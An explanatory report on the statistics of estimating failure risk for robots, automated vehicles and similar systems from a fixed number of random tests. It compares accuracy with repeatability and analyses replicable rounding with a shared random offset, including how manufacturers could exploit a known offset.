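# Reliability and repeatability of risk estimates from a limited number of tests

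## Estimating risk from a limited number of tests

Engineers can rarely work out how often a complex system will fail from its design alone. Instead, they run the system many times under varied conditions and report the share of failed runs as an estimate of the risk. Car makers test automated vehicles this way, and robotics laboratories test walking machines. AI developers do the same with language models, where the condition is a prompt and a failure is a reply that breaks some rule. Time and money limit the number of runs, so the estimate is always based on a small sample of the conditions that will occur in use.

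People who rely on a risk estimate want it to be close to the true risk, with high probability, after a number of tests known in advance. They also want anyone who runs the same programme on the same system to get a matching estimate. The first requirement is a matter of ordinary statistics, and textbooks list how many tests it takes. The second is harder to meet because random sampling gives each tester a different sample.

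### A test as a random draw

In *Repeatable and Reliable Efforts of Accelerated Risk Assessment in Robot Testing*, Capito, Castillo and Weng (2024) study the chance that a two-legged robot falls over when pushed. In each push test, the tester randomly draws the robot's starting state and the location, force and direction of the push. The robot then runs for a fixed number of time steps, and the tester records its state at each one. The test counts as a failure if any recorded state was marked unsafe beforehand, such as the robot being on the floor.

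The random draw needs a distribution, and the risk being estimated depends on which one is chosen. The *nominal distribution*, written p, gives how often each condition arises in the use being assessed. For vehicles, testers often take this distribution from a model of traffic fitted to large records of human driving.

Write x for the condition drawn and ψ(x) for the outcome, 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The *true risk* is then the expected outcome under the nominal distribution, which is how Weng, Capito and colleagues (2025), in *Rethink Repeatable Measures of Robot Performance with Statistical Query*, define it:

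r* = E[ψ(x)], with x drawn from p.

Since ψ takes only the values 0 and 1, this expectation is the probability of failure. Chance events during the test, such as a gust of wind or a random number drawn by the controller, can count as part of x.

Nobody can calculate r* directly for a real robot, because the only way to learn ψ(x) is to run the test. The *Monte Carlo estimate* replaces the expectation with an average over n independent draws:

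r̂ = (ψ(x₁) + … + ψ(xₙ)) / n.

If the robot falls in 37 of 500 tests, the estimate is 0.074. If the test programme were repeated many times, the estimates would average out to r*, with a standard deviation of √(r*(1 − r*)/n).

All this depends on drawing the conditions from p. Much of the vehicle industry prefers scenario-based testing, in which engineers pick situations they expect to be difficult. That may be a good way to find faults, but the share of failures among hand-picked hard cases says little about the share on an ordinary day. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, point out that even a test suite with full coverage of its scenario list leaves the remaining risk unknown. Their own measure, the probability of failure per randomly selected scenario, brings the nominal distribution back in and has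 the same form as r*. (Testers can also draw dangerous conditions more often and correct for it by reweighting, a method with its own costs.)

### What a tolerance costs

A promise about the estimate needs two numbers. The *tolerance* τ is the largest error the user will put up with, and the *error probability* δ is the chance that the error exceeds it anyway. The *test budget* n is what the tester pays. An inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 ties the three together. For n independent outcomes between 0 and 1,

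P(|r̂ − r*| ≥ τ) ≤ 2·exp(−2nτ²).

Requiring the right-hand side to be at most δ, and solving for n, gives

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2τ²).

For τ = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the numerator is ln 200, about 5.30, and the denominator is 0.005, which gives 1,060 tests. With that many tests, the estimate lies within five percentage points of the true risk in at least 99 programmes out of 100.

The required number of tests depends much more strongly on τ than on δ. Reducing δ tenfold, to 0.001, raises the number only to 1,521, because it grows with the logarithm of 1/δ. Reducing τ fivefold, to 0.01, multiplies the number by 25, to 26,492.

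The formula does not depend on the system being tested, so the same 1,060 tests suffice for a pendulum and for a car in city traffic, whatever their true risks, provided that the draws are independent and the system stays the same throughout. A regulator can therefore write the number into a rule before knowing which products it will cover. However, Hoeffding's bound is loose for many systems because it has to cover the worst case, a system that fails about half the time, for which estimates vary most. For a system with a true risk of 0.1, the standard deviation of the estimate after 1,060 tests is about 0.009, and 99% of estimates fall within roughly 0.024 of the true risk, about half the allowed error.

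### Why rare failures are expensive

A tolerance of 0.05 is useless for a system that fails once in ten thousand runs, because an estimate of zero would fall within it, and so would an estimate four hundred times too high. For rare failures, the tolerance has to shrink with the risk, which requires more tests.

Showing that a risk is below a given level takes the fewest tests when none of them fails. If the true risk is r, the chance of n tests without a failure is (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of r at which this chance falls to 5%. Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05. For small r, the solution is close to 3/n, because ln(1 − r) ≈ −r and ln 0.05 ≈ −3. So 300 tests without a failure support a claim that the risk is below about 1%, and a claim that it is below one in a million requires three million.

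Here, "95%" means that if the failure rate were above the limit, a failure-free record of this length would occur at most 5% of the time (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*). It does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below the limit. That claim would also require a judgment about the system made before the tests.

Road testing of automated vehicles is the standard example of how many tests a risk estimate can require. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock treated each mile as one test and started from the 2013 American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a vehicle does no worse, its makers would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to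 cover that distance. If one death occurred along the way, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles, based on the report's general formula.

Measuring the rate takes far longer than bounding it. When failures are rare, the relative precision of an estimate depends almost entirely on the number of failures observed. With x failures, the 95% interval extends about 1.96/√x of the estimate to either side, so a precision of 20% requires 96 failures. At the human death rate, 96 deaths correspond to 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock calculate that showing a car is 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, would take 11 billion miles. Showing a 5% improvement would take 215 billion.

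| Distance needed at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failures; rate no worse than human | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate shown to be 20% better than human (80% power) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

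Hoeffding's bound would require far more miles, about 390 quadrillion for a tolerance of 20% of the death rate and δ = 0.05, because it does not account for how little the outcomes vary when nearly all of them are zero. The 8.8 billion figure does account for this, but only by assuming the failure rate in order to choose the mileage. A tester who fixes the budget in advance, for systems whose risks are unknown, does not know that rate.

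Ten years later, driverless cars are starting to reach the required mileage. *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026), from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), estimates the 2025 death rate at 1.10 per 100 million miles. At that rate, the distance that must be driven without a death is about 272 million miles. The robotaxi company Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. This does not prove the claim about deaths, because Waymo's published table groups deaths with serious injuries and so does not show whether the miles were free of deaths. The miles also come from a handful of cities rather than the whole country.

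Its other figures, though, show how the number of events affects precision. Injury crashes occurred at 0.67 per million miles against a human benchmark of 3.77. That is roughly 180 crashes, enough to estimate the rate to within about 15%. For crashes with serious injury or death, the published reduction implies only about three events. An exact 95% interval around a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so the rate is known only very roughly. Three events where human drivers would have had 58 is still ample evidence that the rate is lower, because showing that a risk is far below a limit is much easier than estimating the risk.

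A Bayesian approach can reduce the miles needed by counting what engineers knew before the driving began. *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs*, by Lorenzo Strigini of City, University of London, gives an example in which 90% prior confidence that a car meets a goal stricter than the required limit cuts the clean mileage needed to about a quarter of RAND's figure. With only 10% prior confidence, the car needs more miles than RAND's figure. This reduction is valid if the prior confidence is well founded. But the approach makes agreement harder, since two assessors who start from 90% and 10% will reach different conclusions from the same driving log.

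### Who repeats a test programme, and what they must share

A manufacturer runs a safety test during development. A test house, an independent laboratory that certifies products, may repeat it before the product goes on sale, and a regulator may repeat it after a complaint or as a spot check. If their results fall on different sides of a legal limit, somebody has to decide which one counts, and the manufacturer has an incentive to keep retesting until it gets a passing result. Capito and colleagues argue that for standard tests, agreement can be guaranteed only by proof at the design stage, before anyone runs the test.

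A proof helps only if the parties use the same system, nominal distribution and definition of failure. In practice, they can easily differ on any of these.

The system doesn't stay the same because manufacturers keep updating it. Strigini thinks it would be crazy to treat a car with a long clean record as having no experience after a software upgrade meant to make it safer, but how much evidence the earlier miles provide depends on how confident one is that the upgrade was an improvement. For a repeated test, the practical solution is to keep the software version fixed. The RAND calculation also implicitly requires a fixed version, since it assumes that every mile has an equal and independent chance of failure.

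The nominal distribution matters about as much as the driver. In Waymo's published human benchmarks, which are adjusted to the areas where its cars drive, injury crashes occur at 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Two testers could evaluate the same car without error and report risks that differ by a factor of three if one sampled conditions from San Francisco and the other from Phoenix.

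"Failure" can mean a crash, a death, a near miss or a moment when a human took over the wheel, depending on the assessor, as Zhao and colleagues note in their paper on scenario testing. Even "crash" is ambiguous. American operators of automated vehicles must report any contact that allegedly causes damage, while most data on human drivers include only crashes reported to police, and the regulator estimates that about 60% of property-damage crashes are not. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) covers an independent study that found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles. Waymo's own figures are reductions of 82% for injury crashes and 95% for serious ones. The studies cover different mileage and probably different sets of crashes, so the gap between their results doesn't show that either assessor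 measured badly.

Even if the parties fix all three, their estimates will differ by chance because each party draws its own random conditions. This would happen even if their laboratories and procedures were identical, which they seldom are.

### Words that change meaning between fields

In metrology, the science of measurement, *repeatability* is the agreement between repeated results, and *accuracy* is the closeness of a result to the true value. Weng and colleagues take both terms from ISO 5725. In psychometrics, the study of psychological tests, *reliability* means the consistency of scores. Theoretical computer scientists first called their version of this property *reproducibility* and now mostly say *replicability*. Reliability engineers, however, use *reliability* for a property of the product. In the RAND report, it is one minus the vehicle's failure rate per mile and does not describe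 how good the estimate is.

Here, *reliability* means that an estimate meets a stated tolerance and error probability, within a budget fixed in advance, for every system in a stated class. *Repeatability* means that two independent runs of the same programme on the same system return the same number with high probability. Capito and colleagues use the same terms but make repeatability a precondition of reliability, whereas this report treats the two separately. Metrologists usually don't require exact agreement. They report a standard deviation, or the interval that should contain 95% of repeated measurements, and accept that the last digits will vary.

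## Why an accurate estimate need not be a repeatable one

A programme is *reliable* for a class of systems if, for every system in the class, it takes at most n tests and

P(|r̂ − r*| ≤ τ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Now let two testers run the programme on the same system. They draw their conditions independently, though they may agree on some random numbers beforehand, and they get estimates r̂₁ and r̂₂. The programme is *repeatable* if, for every system in the class,

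P(r̂₁ = r̂₂) ≥ 1 − ρ.

This second condition comes from theoretical computer science. *Reproducibility in Learning* (Impagliazzo, Lei and colleagues, 2022) requires an algorithm to return the same output on two separate samples from one distribution, except with probability ρ, when both runs use the same internal random numbers. The first condition compares an estimate with the true risk r*, while the second compares it with another tester's estimate, so a programme can easily meet one and fail the other.

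The word "independently" matters because two laboratories that run the same list of conditions will count the same failures if the system always reacts in the same way. The second run then checks only the laboratory's work, since any bad luck in drawing the list affects both estimates equally. *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges* (2026) describes a robot benchmark in which laboratories can draw their set-ups independently or share some or all of them. Sharing makes comparisons between robots more efficient, while fresh draws give more information about unseen set-ups and stop developers from tuning a robot to a known list.

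### Agreement without accuracy

Suppose a programme runs no tests and always reports a failure rate of 0.5. Any two testers will agree, so ρ = 0. For a system that fails once in a hundred runs, the estimate is wrong by 0.49. Weng and colleagues use nearly the same example, an algorithm that ignores its data and returns the centre of the possible range.

A constant estimate of 0.5 fails reliability only because reliability covers a whole class of systems. If every system in the class had a true risk between 0.45 and 0.55, reporting 0.5 without running any tests would always be within 0.05 of the truth.

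Two testers can be certain of reporting the same estimate only if the estimate ignores the data. If the true risk lies strictly between 0 and 1, every possible record of n outcomes has some chance of occurring, so one tester may see only failures and the other none. If their reports never differ, the report must be the same for every record. A useful programme therefore has to accept some chance of disagreement. *Replicable Conformal Prediction* (Papamichalis, Ruane and Papamichalis, 2026) proves a similar result for conformal prediction, in which a classifier returns a set of labels that contains the right one with a stated probability.

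### Accuracy without agreement

A plain Monte Carlo estimate can be accurate without being repeatable. Suppose two testers each run 10,000 tests on a system with a true risk of 0.01. Each estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.001, and 99% of such estimates fall within 0.0026 of the true risk. But the two testers get the same estimate only if they count the same number of failures.

The number of failures K has variance σ² = n·r*(1 − r*), which is 99 here. The chance that two independent counts coincide is the sum of P(K = k)² over all k. When σ is large, a bell curve with standard deviation σ approximates the distribution of K closely, and the integral of its square gives

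P(K₁ = K₂) ≈ 1/(2σ√π).

With σ = 9.95, this is about 0.028. The two testers report the same number in 2.8% of cases, or one pair in 35.

More testing makes exact agreement rarer, because σ grows with the square root of n. With a million tests each, the estimates are ten times as accurate, but only 0.28% of pairs agree. Weng and colleagues write that a more accurate algorithm also tends to be more repeatable, and that enough testing would naturally bring repeatability. This is true of how close the estimates are, and usually true of whether rounded estimates match. But their own definition requires exact equality, which becomes less likely for raw estimates as accuracy improves.

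Very rare failures are an exception. If the true risk is one in a million, two runs of 10,000 tests agree about 98% of the time, nearly always because both testers see no failures and report zero. They would agree even more often on a system ten times safer, so a reader could not use these reports to tell which system is safer.

### What accuracy does guarantee

Accurate estimates do have to be close to each other. If both lie within τ of the true risk, then

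|r̂₁ − r̂₂| ≤ |r̂₁ − r*| + |r* − r̂₂| ≤ 2τ.

Each run misses the true value by more than τ with probability at most δ, so at least one of two runs does so with probability at most 2δ. Every reliable programme is therefore *approximately repeatable*, meaning that two runs return numbers within 2τ of each other with probability at least 1 − 2δ. For the programme of 1,060 tests with τ = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, two runs agree to within 0.10 with probability at least 98%. *Approximate Replicability in Learning* (Hopkins, Impagliazzo and Ye, 2026) describes this kind of agreement as essentially automatic when estimating an average.

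The 2τ bound is pessimistic, since a gap that large occurs only when the two estimates have large errors in opposite directions. Applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the difference between the two averages shows that the gap is at most √2·τ, about 0.071, in at least 99% of pairs.

ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2023), the current Part 1 of the standard ISO 5725, expresses this kind of agreement as a "repeatability limit", which the difference between two results should not exceed 95% of the time. For a system with a true risk of 0.1 and 1,060 tests per run, the limit is about 0.026.

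The inequality also implies that if two estimates are more than 2τ apart, at least one of them is wrong by more than τ. However, two estimates that agree may both be inaccurate.

### Agreement on a wrong number

Suppose two laboratories use the same camera system to detect a robot's falls, and it misses one fall in five. If the robot's true risk of falling is 0.10, both laboratories will get estimates near 0.08, about 0.02 too low. With a million tests each, their estimates will almost always lie within 0.001 of each other but will still be too low by about the same amount.

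Each estimate is the true risk plus a shared bias b plus the laboratory's own random error. Because b cancels when one estimate is subtracted from the other, a close match is evidence that the random errors are small but provides no evidence about b.

ISO distinguishes *precision*, the agreement between results, from *trueness*, the absence of bias. To measure a bias that all laboratories share, they need an accepted reference value, such as the certified mass of a standard weight. If nothing better is available, ISO allows the average of a specified population of measurements as the reference. But if every measurement comes from the same faulty detector, that average includes the fault and the bias appears to be zero. A robot with a certified risk of falling could serve as the reference instead, but someone would first have to measure that risk by other means.

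### How two robotics papers define the terms

In their abstract and introduction, Capito and colleagues use "reliability" for roughly the property defined above. They promise a highly accurate estimate, with high probability, from a finite number of tests fixed beforehand, across a set of systems. But their formal definition sets no condition on the error. A programme is "γ-reliable" if it is repeatable and never takes more than γ tests on any system in the class.

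An estimate can be γ-reliable without being accurate. For example, a tester could push the robot once, ignore what happens and always report 0.5. This programme is perfectly repeatable and never takes more than one test, so it is γ-reliable with γ = 1 for every robot, however stable or unstable.

The repeatability condition also has a gap, because Capito and colleagues require only that it hold "for some" β between 0 and 1, where β is the chance that two runs differ. Plain Monte Carlo with 1,060 tests meets the condition with β = 0.99, since two runs agree at least 1.7% of the time whatever the true risk. But they call plain Monte Carlo unrepeatable, so they clearly have a small β in mind. The definition works as intended only if the testers choose β first.

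These faults are in the definitions, not the aim. The main theorem in the same paper does state a tolerance and an error probability, but only for one proposed algorithm. Another programme could be called "γ-reliable" without them.

Weng and colleagues, who include the earlier paper's three authors, drop the word "reliability" and call an estimate accurate if it lies within γ of the true value with probability at least 1 − c. This definition correctly rules out the constant estimate. However, their definitions no longer cap the number of tests, because their method uses a stopping rule that ends testing once the results look precise enough. Reliability as defined above requires both the 2025 paper's accuracy condition and the 2024 paper's fixed cap.

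The later paper also defines "the same programme" more loosely. Two runs may use different random seeds, sampling distributions or software, as long as both follow the same overall specification. This looser definition suits independent laboratories, which rarely have identical code.

The symbols are easy to confuse because γ stands for a number of tests in one paper and an error in the other. Impagliazzo and colleagues use τ, δ and ρ as they appear above.

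| Quantity | Symbol | Capito and colleagues | Weng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerance | τ | τ | γ before rounding, γ + α/2 after |
| Error probability | δ | ε | c |
| Chance that two runs differ | ρ | β | β |
| Cap on the number of tests | n | γ | none |
| Cell width for rounding | α | α | α |

Weng and colleagues also remark that confidence in repeatability can never exceed confidence in accuracy. Their own constant example contradicts this, because its estimates always agree but are never accurate. The remark rests on the inequality (1 − δ)² ≥ 1 − ρ, in the symbols above. Their method of choosing the cell width, which starts from an accurate estimate, requires this inequality, but it does not hold for test programmes in general.

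### When the same number is worth demanding

If an engineer wants to know whether a new controller has cut the risk of falling from 10% to 5%, it doesn't matter if a colleague's estimate differs in the third decimal place. There is a case for exact agreement only when a rule turns the estimate into a decision.

Suppose a certificate requires an estimated risk of at most 0.10, with 1,060 tests per run. If a system's true risk is 0.095, two testers will reach opposite verdicts about 40% of the time, even though their estimates typically differ by only one percentage point. If the true risk is 0.08, they will disagree less than 2% of the time. More tests narrow the range of true risks for which testers often disagree, but if the true risk is exactly 0.10, they will disagree about half the time however many tests they run.

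If the testers report identical numbers, any verdict calculated from those numbers is identical too. Impagliazzo and colleagues list this as one advantage of requiring identical outputs, and another is that identity is far easier to verify than similarity. Identical outputs also matter for published ratings, because a regulator's repeat test may otherwise produce a different figure from the one a buyer sees. They matter for rankings too, because small random differences can reverse the order of two systems with nearly equal risks, as happened with two walking controllers that Capito and colleagues tested. If repeat tests give identical estimates, the order or tie stays the same.

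Exact agreement also leaves a manufacturer little to gain by retesting until the product passes. With a true risk of 0.11 and a limit of 0.10, a single run of 1,060 tests passes about 16% of the time, and at least one of ten runs passes about 83% of the time. If the programme is repeatable with ρ = 0.01, each of the nine later runs differs from the first with probability at most 0.01, so all ten give the same estimate at least 91% of the time.

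Papamichalis and colleagues prove this bound, (M − 1)ρ for M runs, assuming nobody changes the shared random numbers between runs. They also simulated the abuse by having a party calibrate a classifier 20 times, aiming for label sets that contain the right answer 90% of the time, and keep the worst version. That version's sets contained the right answer only 89.2% of the time. With a repeatable calibration at ρ = 0.01, the 20 attempts produced more than one version in 1.3% of trials.

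Repeatable verdicts can still be wrong. If a repeatable test passes an unsafe system on the first run, nearly every later run will pass it too.

Scientists generally don't require a replication to produce an identical result. *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), a report by the US National Academies, counts two studies as replicated if their results are consistent given the uncertainty in the system under study. The Error Statistics blog post *National Academies of Science* (2019) quotes the report's further conclusion that it is "restrictive and unreliable" to accept a replication only when both studies pass a significance threshold, and better to compare how similar the distributions of observations are. By this standard, testers who report 0.094 and 0.102 agree, and the problem comes from a certificate that gives those two estimates opposite results.

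Another option is to change the decision rule rather than the estimate. *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), guidance from the United Kingdom's accreditation service, UKAS, explains why a simple acceptance limit is not a valid decision rule on its own. A common remedy is a guard band, a safety margin between the legal limit and the highest estimate that passes. In the example above, a margin of 0.02 would let fewer unsafe systems pass, but testers would still disagree, now about systems with a true risk near 0.08.

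An "undecided" zone wider than 2τ between pass and fail makes it very unlikely that one tester will pass a system and another will fail it. Two estimates that are each within τ of the true risk are within 2τ of each other, so they cannot fall on opposite sides of the zone. However, some systems get no verdict, and one tester may still say "pass" where another says "undecided".

Exact agreement requires shared random numbers and many extra tests. It also relies on rounding, so any remaining disagreements are at least one interval wide. Papamichalis and colleagues measured the effect with the language model Llama-3.2-1B, using sets of possible next tokens (words or parts of words). Repeatable calibration raised the share of identical pairs from 4% to 89%, but the average number of tokens by which two testers' sets differed rose from 5.0 to 15.1 because the rare mismatches were so large. Someone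 who mainly wants estimates to be close on average would do better without repeatable calibration.

As a compromise, regulators who cannot arrange shared random numbers can have all testers round to the same fixed intervals, each wider than 2τ. Unrounded estimates within τ of the true risk then span at most one boundary, so each tester reports one of the same two neighbouring values with probability at least 1 − δ. Papamichalis and colleagues prove a version of this for their classifiers. They also prove that, without shared random numbers, no accurate procedure can reduce the two possible values to one for every system in the class.

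## Rounding with a shared random offset

Testers who share one random number in advance can usually reduce the two possible values to one. The method comes from Impagliazzo and colleagues, who designed it for *statistical queries*, meaning estimates of the average of a bounded function over an unknown distribution. A failure rate is such an average, so the method works unchanged for risk tests. The underlying trick is older, and *List and Certificate Complexities in Replicable Learning* (Dixon, Pavan and colleagues, 2023) cites similar rounding schemes going back to 1999.

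### The procedure

The testers first agree on τ, δ and ρ, which determine a cell width α and a number of tests n. Then they proceed as follows.

1. One party draws the *random offset*, a number between 0 and α with every value equally likely, and gives it to all testers.
2. Everyone cuts the scale from 0 to 1 into cells. The first cell runs from 0 to the offset. Each later cell is α wide, except that the last one stops at 1.
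3. Each tester draws n fresh conditions, runs the tests and computes the share of failures, as in a plain Monte Carlo estimate.
4. Each tester reports the midpoint of the cell that contains this share.

Suppose α is 0.0926 and the offset is 0.031. The cell boundaries then lie at 0.031, 0.1236, 0.2162 and so on. If two testers find failure shares of 0.0989 and 0.1013, both fall in the cell between 0.031 and 0.1236, so both testers report its midpoint, 0.0773.

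### Why the reports are accurate and usually match

Rounding adds an error of its own, so the unrounded estimate has to be closer to the true risk than τ. Impagliazzo and colleagues call this tighter limit τ′ and choose

α = 2τ / (1 + ρ − 2δ) and τ′ = τ(ρ − 2δ) / (1 + ρ − 2δ).

With enough tests, the unrounded estimate is within τ′ of the true risk, except with probability δ. Rounding it to the midpoint of its cell moves it by at most α/2, so the rounded estimate is within τ′ + α/2 = τ of the true risk, except with the same probability δ.

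To show repeatability, *Theory of Replicable ML* (Sorrell, 2025) separates two ways the reports can differ. First, the unrounded estimates may be more than 2τ′ apart. At least one of them must then miss the true risk by more than τ′, which happens with probability at most 2δ. Second, the estimates may be within 2τ′ of each other but have a cell boundary between them. The boundaries are α apart and the random offset shifts them all together, so a gap of length g contains a boundary with probability g/α. Here, that is at most 2τ′/α, which equals ρ − 2δ. Adding the two bounds shows that the reports differ with probability at most ρ.

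This also explains the settings of α and τ′, which are the only values that satisfy both τ′ + α/2 = τ and 2τ′/α = ρ − 2δ, and so use exactly the allowed error and the allowed disagreement. They make sense only if ρ is larger than 2δ, since otherwise bad samples alone could use up the whole allowance for disagreement.

The proof assumes that the offset does not depend on the test results or the system's true risk, an assumption that matters a good deal in practice.

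### What it costs in an example

Take τ = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, for which accuracy alone required 1,060 tests, and let two testers disagree at most 10% of the time, so ρ = 0.1. Then ρ − 2δ = 0.08, and

α = 0.1 / 1.08 ≈ 0.0926 and τ′ = 0.05 × 0.08 / 1.08 ≈ 0.0037.

Hoeffding's bound with τ′ in place of τ gives

n ≥ ln(200) / (2 × 0.0037037²) ≈ 193,124.

Each tester therefore has to run about 182 times as many tests. At one test a minute, day and night, 1,060 push tests on a robot take about 18 hours, while 193,124 take 134 days.

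Nearly all of this effort serves to make the testers' reports agree. Each tester measures the risk to within about 0.4 percentage points, then reports a number that may be 5 points off. Sampling error accounts for 7% of the tolerance and rounding for the other 93%. For a given offset, testers can report at most 12 different values between 0 and 1.

The 10% is a ceiling, and actual disagreement is rarer because estimates seldom land at opposite ends of the range allowed for them. The chance that two reports differ is the average gap between the estimates divided by α. For a true risk of 0.1, this comes to about 0.8%, and for a true risk of 0.5, where estimates vary most, to about 1.4%. (Whether a different method could promise 10% with fewer tests is a separate question.)

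Capito and colleagues, who applied the procedure to robot testing, give a larger number of tests:

n = 4·ln(2/δ) / (2τ²(ρ − 2δ)²).

In the example, this is 662,290. The formula comes from the last line of the original accuracy proof, which replaces (1 + ρ − 2δ)² with 4 to simplify the expression. Testers setting an actual budget can use the exact value instead, which reduces the number of tests by more than two thirds.

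The pseudocode in the same paper also has an error. For an estimate r above the offset a, the midpoint of the cell containing r is a + α/2 + α·⌊(r − a)/α⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. The printed formula omits the first a and rounds to the nearest whole number. It can therefore put the reported value a full cell width from the estimate, outside the promised tolerance. The accompanying text describes the step correctly, so implementations should follow the text.

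### Why the offset has to be random

Suppose the testers always use cells with a boundary at 0.10 instead of drawing a random offset. Two testers will then disagree about half the time on a system whose true risk is exactly 0.10, just as they would with a pass limit of 0.10.

If a system's true risk is exactly 0.10, its estimate is equally likely to fall on either side of 0.10, even after 193,124 tests, when a typical estimate is only 0.0007 away. With a true risk of 0.102, that many tests would bring disagreement below 1%. But repeatability must hold for every system in the class, including the one on the boundary.

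With a random offset, no system's true risk is always near a rounding boundary. In the example, only 8% of the possible offsets put a boundary within τ′ of the true risk, whatever that risk is.

No accurate procedure can guarantee a single answer without shared random numbers. Dixon and colleagues prove this for estimating a coin's unknown bias, which is the same problem as estimating a system's unknown risk. Suppose that, for every system, a procedure using n tests returned one particular answer at least two thirds of the time, and that this answer was always within τ of the true risk. Suppose also that there is a row of robots in which each robot's risk of falling is 1/(10n) higher than the previous one's, and the last robot's risk is more than 2τ higher than the first's.

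A change of 1/(10n) in the risk changes the probability of any result of n tests by at most 1/10. The first robot's usual answer therefore comes up for the second robot at least 2/3 − 1/10 of the time, or about 57%. The second robot's own usual answer comes up at least 2/3 of the time. If these were different answers, their probabilities would add up to more than one, so the two robots must have the same usual answer. The same reasoning applies to each neighboring pair, so every robot in the row has the same usual answer, but no single number is within τ of both the first robot's risk and the last one's.

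Raising the number of tests only makes the steps smaller and the row longer. For 1,060 tests and a tolerance of 0.05, the row needs roughly a thousand robots. Any accurate procedure must change its answer somewhere along the row, and testers who examine a robot near that point will disagree about its risk.

The proof works for any share above one half, not just two thirds. *The Role of Randomness in Stability* (Hopkins and Moran, 2025) cites the general result that, without shared randomness, no procedure for a non-trivial statistical task can guarantee agreement more than half the time. Fixed cells come close to that limit, because two estimates rounded to them agree about half the time when the true risk is on a boundary.

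### Settling for a list of two

Without shared random numbers, testers can use the fixed rounding described earlier, which leaves two possible reports. In Dixon and colleagues' version, testers estimate the risk to within τ/2 and round to the nearest multiple of τ. With τ = 0.05, a system with a true risk of 0.12 is reported as either 0.10 or 0.15, except with probability δ. By Hoeffding's bound, this takes 4,239 tests, four times the number needed for accuracy alone.

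This property is called *list replicability*. Each system has a list of at most k acceptable answers, and every tester's report is on the list with high probability. The list depends only on the system, so it is the same for every tester.

The list of possible reports gets longer when a programme reports several risks at once, such as a robot's risk of falling and its risk of hitting someone. If testers round each of d risks separately, two possible values for each make up to 2ᵈ possible reports, or 1,024 for ten risks. Dixon and colleagues reduce this to d + 1, or 11 for ten risks, by using cells that fit together like staggered bricks, and prove that no procedure can do better. Chen, Bastan and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of List Replicability*, found that with the shortest list, the total number of tests grows with d² instead of d, leaving aside logarithmic factors. Ten risks therefore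 take roughly ten times as many tests as they would without the list requirement.

A regulator certifying a single risk can run 4,239 tests and get one of two possible answers, or run 193,124 tests and get the same answer most of the time. Running fewer tests looks attractive unless the two answers fall on different sides of a legal limit.

### How much randomness the testers need

Dixon and colleagues choose the offset from a small set of evenly spaced values. The spacing is at least as wide as the range in which good estimates fall, so at most one offset puts a boundary inside that range. With 16 offsets, at most one in 16 is bad for any given system. Adding 2δ for bad samples gives a bound of about 8% on the probability of disagreement, within the 10% allowed in the example.

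Four coin tosses are enough to pick one of 16 offsets, and an official could make them in front of witnesses. Using so few offsets requires more tests, about 306,000 by their error formula. Hopkins and Moran prove a general bound on the number of random bits, which is five for a single risk and ρ = 0.1. Generating enough shared randomness is therefore easy, but deciding who draws it and who gets to see it is difficult.

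### Who draws the offset, and when

All testers have to use the same offset. If each drew their own, their cells would have different midpoints and their reports would almost never match. They still draw their test conditions separately.

Capito and colleagues suggest that whoever initiates the testing, such as a regulator or standards body, should draw the offset and share it with test operators as a "secret" code. Weng and colleagues also have the initiator fix the cells and pass them to whoever repeats the test, but argue that any fixed cells will do. Neither paper discusses what a manufacturer could do with the offset.

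A manufacturer who could choose the offset after testing could use it to pass a robot that exceeds the legal limit. Suppose the limit is 0.10 and a robot's true risk is 0.12. An offset of 0.0354 creates a cell from 0.0354 to 0.1280, so the reported risk is 0.0817 and the robot passes. The true risk is far enough from both boundaries that nearly every honest repeat with the same offset would give the same report. About 28% of all offsets let this robot pass, so a manufacturer allowed to redraw a few times would probably find one. The reported risk is still within the tolerance of 0.05, and neither of the two guarantees rules this out.

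Knowing the offset in advance is almost as useful, because manufacturers then know where the rounding boundaries are. American fuel economy labels, for example, show whole numbers, so a car rated at 29.49 miles per gallon gets a 29 and one rated at 29.50 gets a 30. The US Gas Guzzler Tax has similar steps, and at one of them a drop from 14.5 to 14.4 miles per gallon raises the tax by $900. In *Car Notches*, Sallee and Slemrod (2010) found that car makers adjusted their cars to land just on the better side of both kinds of boundary.

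Makers would be more tempted to aim just below a boundary if risk cells were nearly ten percentage points wide. Suppose a maker knows that a boundary lies at 0.1236. Cutting the true risk from 0.13 to 0.115 lowers the reported risk from 0.170 to 0.077, but further cuts don't lower it again until the true risk falls to 0.031. Some makers would therefore stop very close to the boundary, where testers disagree most. The 8% figure would no longer apply to their products, because they would have chosen the true risk based on the offset.

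Keeping the offset secret is a weak defence, because anyone who knows α can work out the cell boundaries from the first published midpoint. In the example, subtracting half a cell width from 0.0773 gives a boundary at 0.031.

It is safer to draw the offset after the maker has handed over a fixed version of the system. The maker can't adjust the system after that, so publishing the offset does no harm. The regulator has to file the offset with the version number so that later testers of that version can use it, and each updated version needs a new offset.

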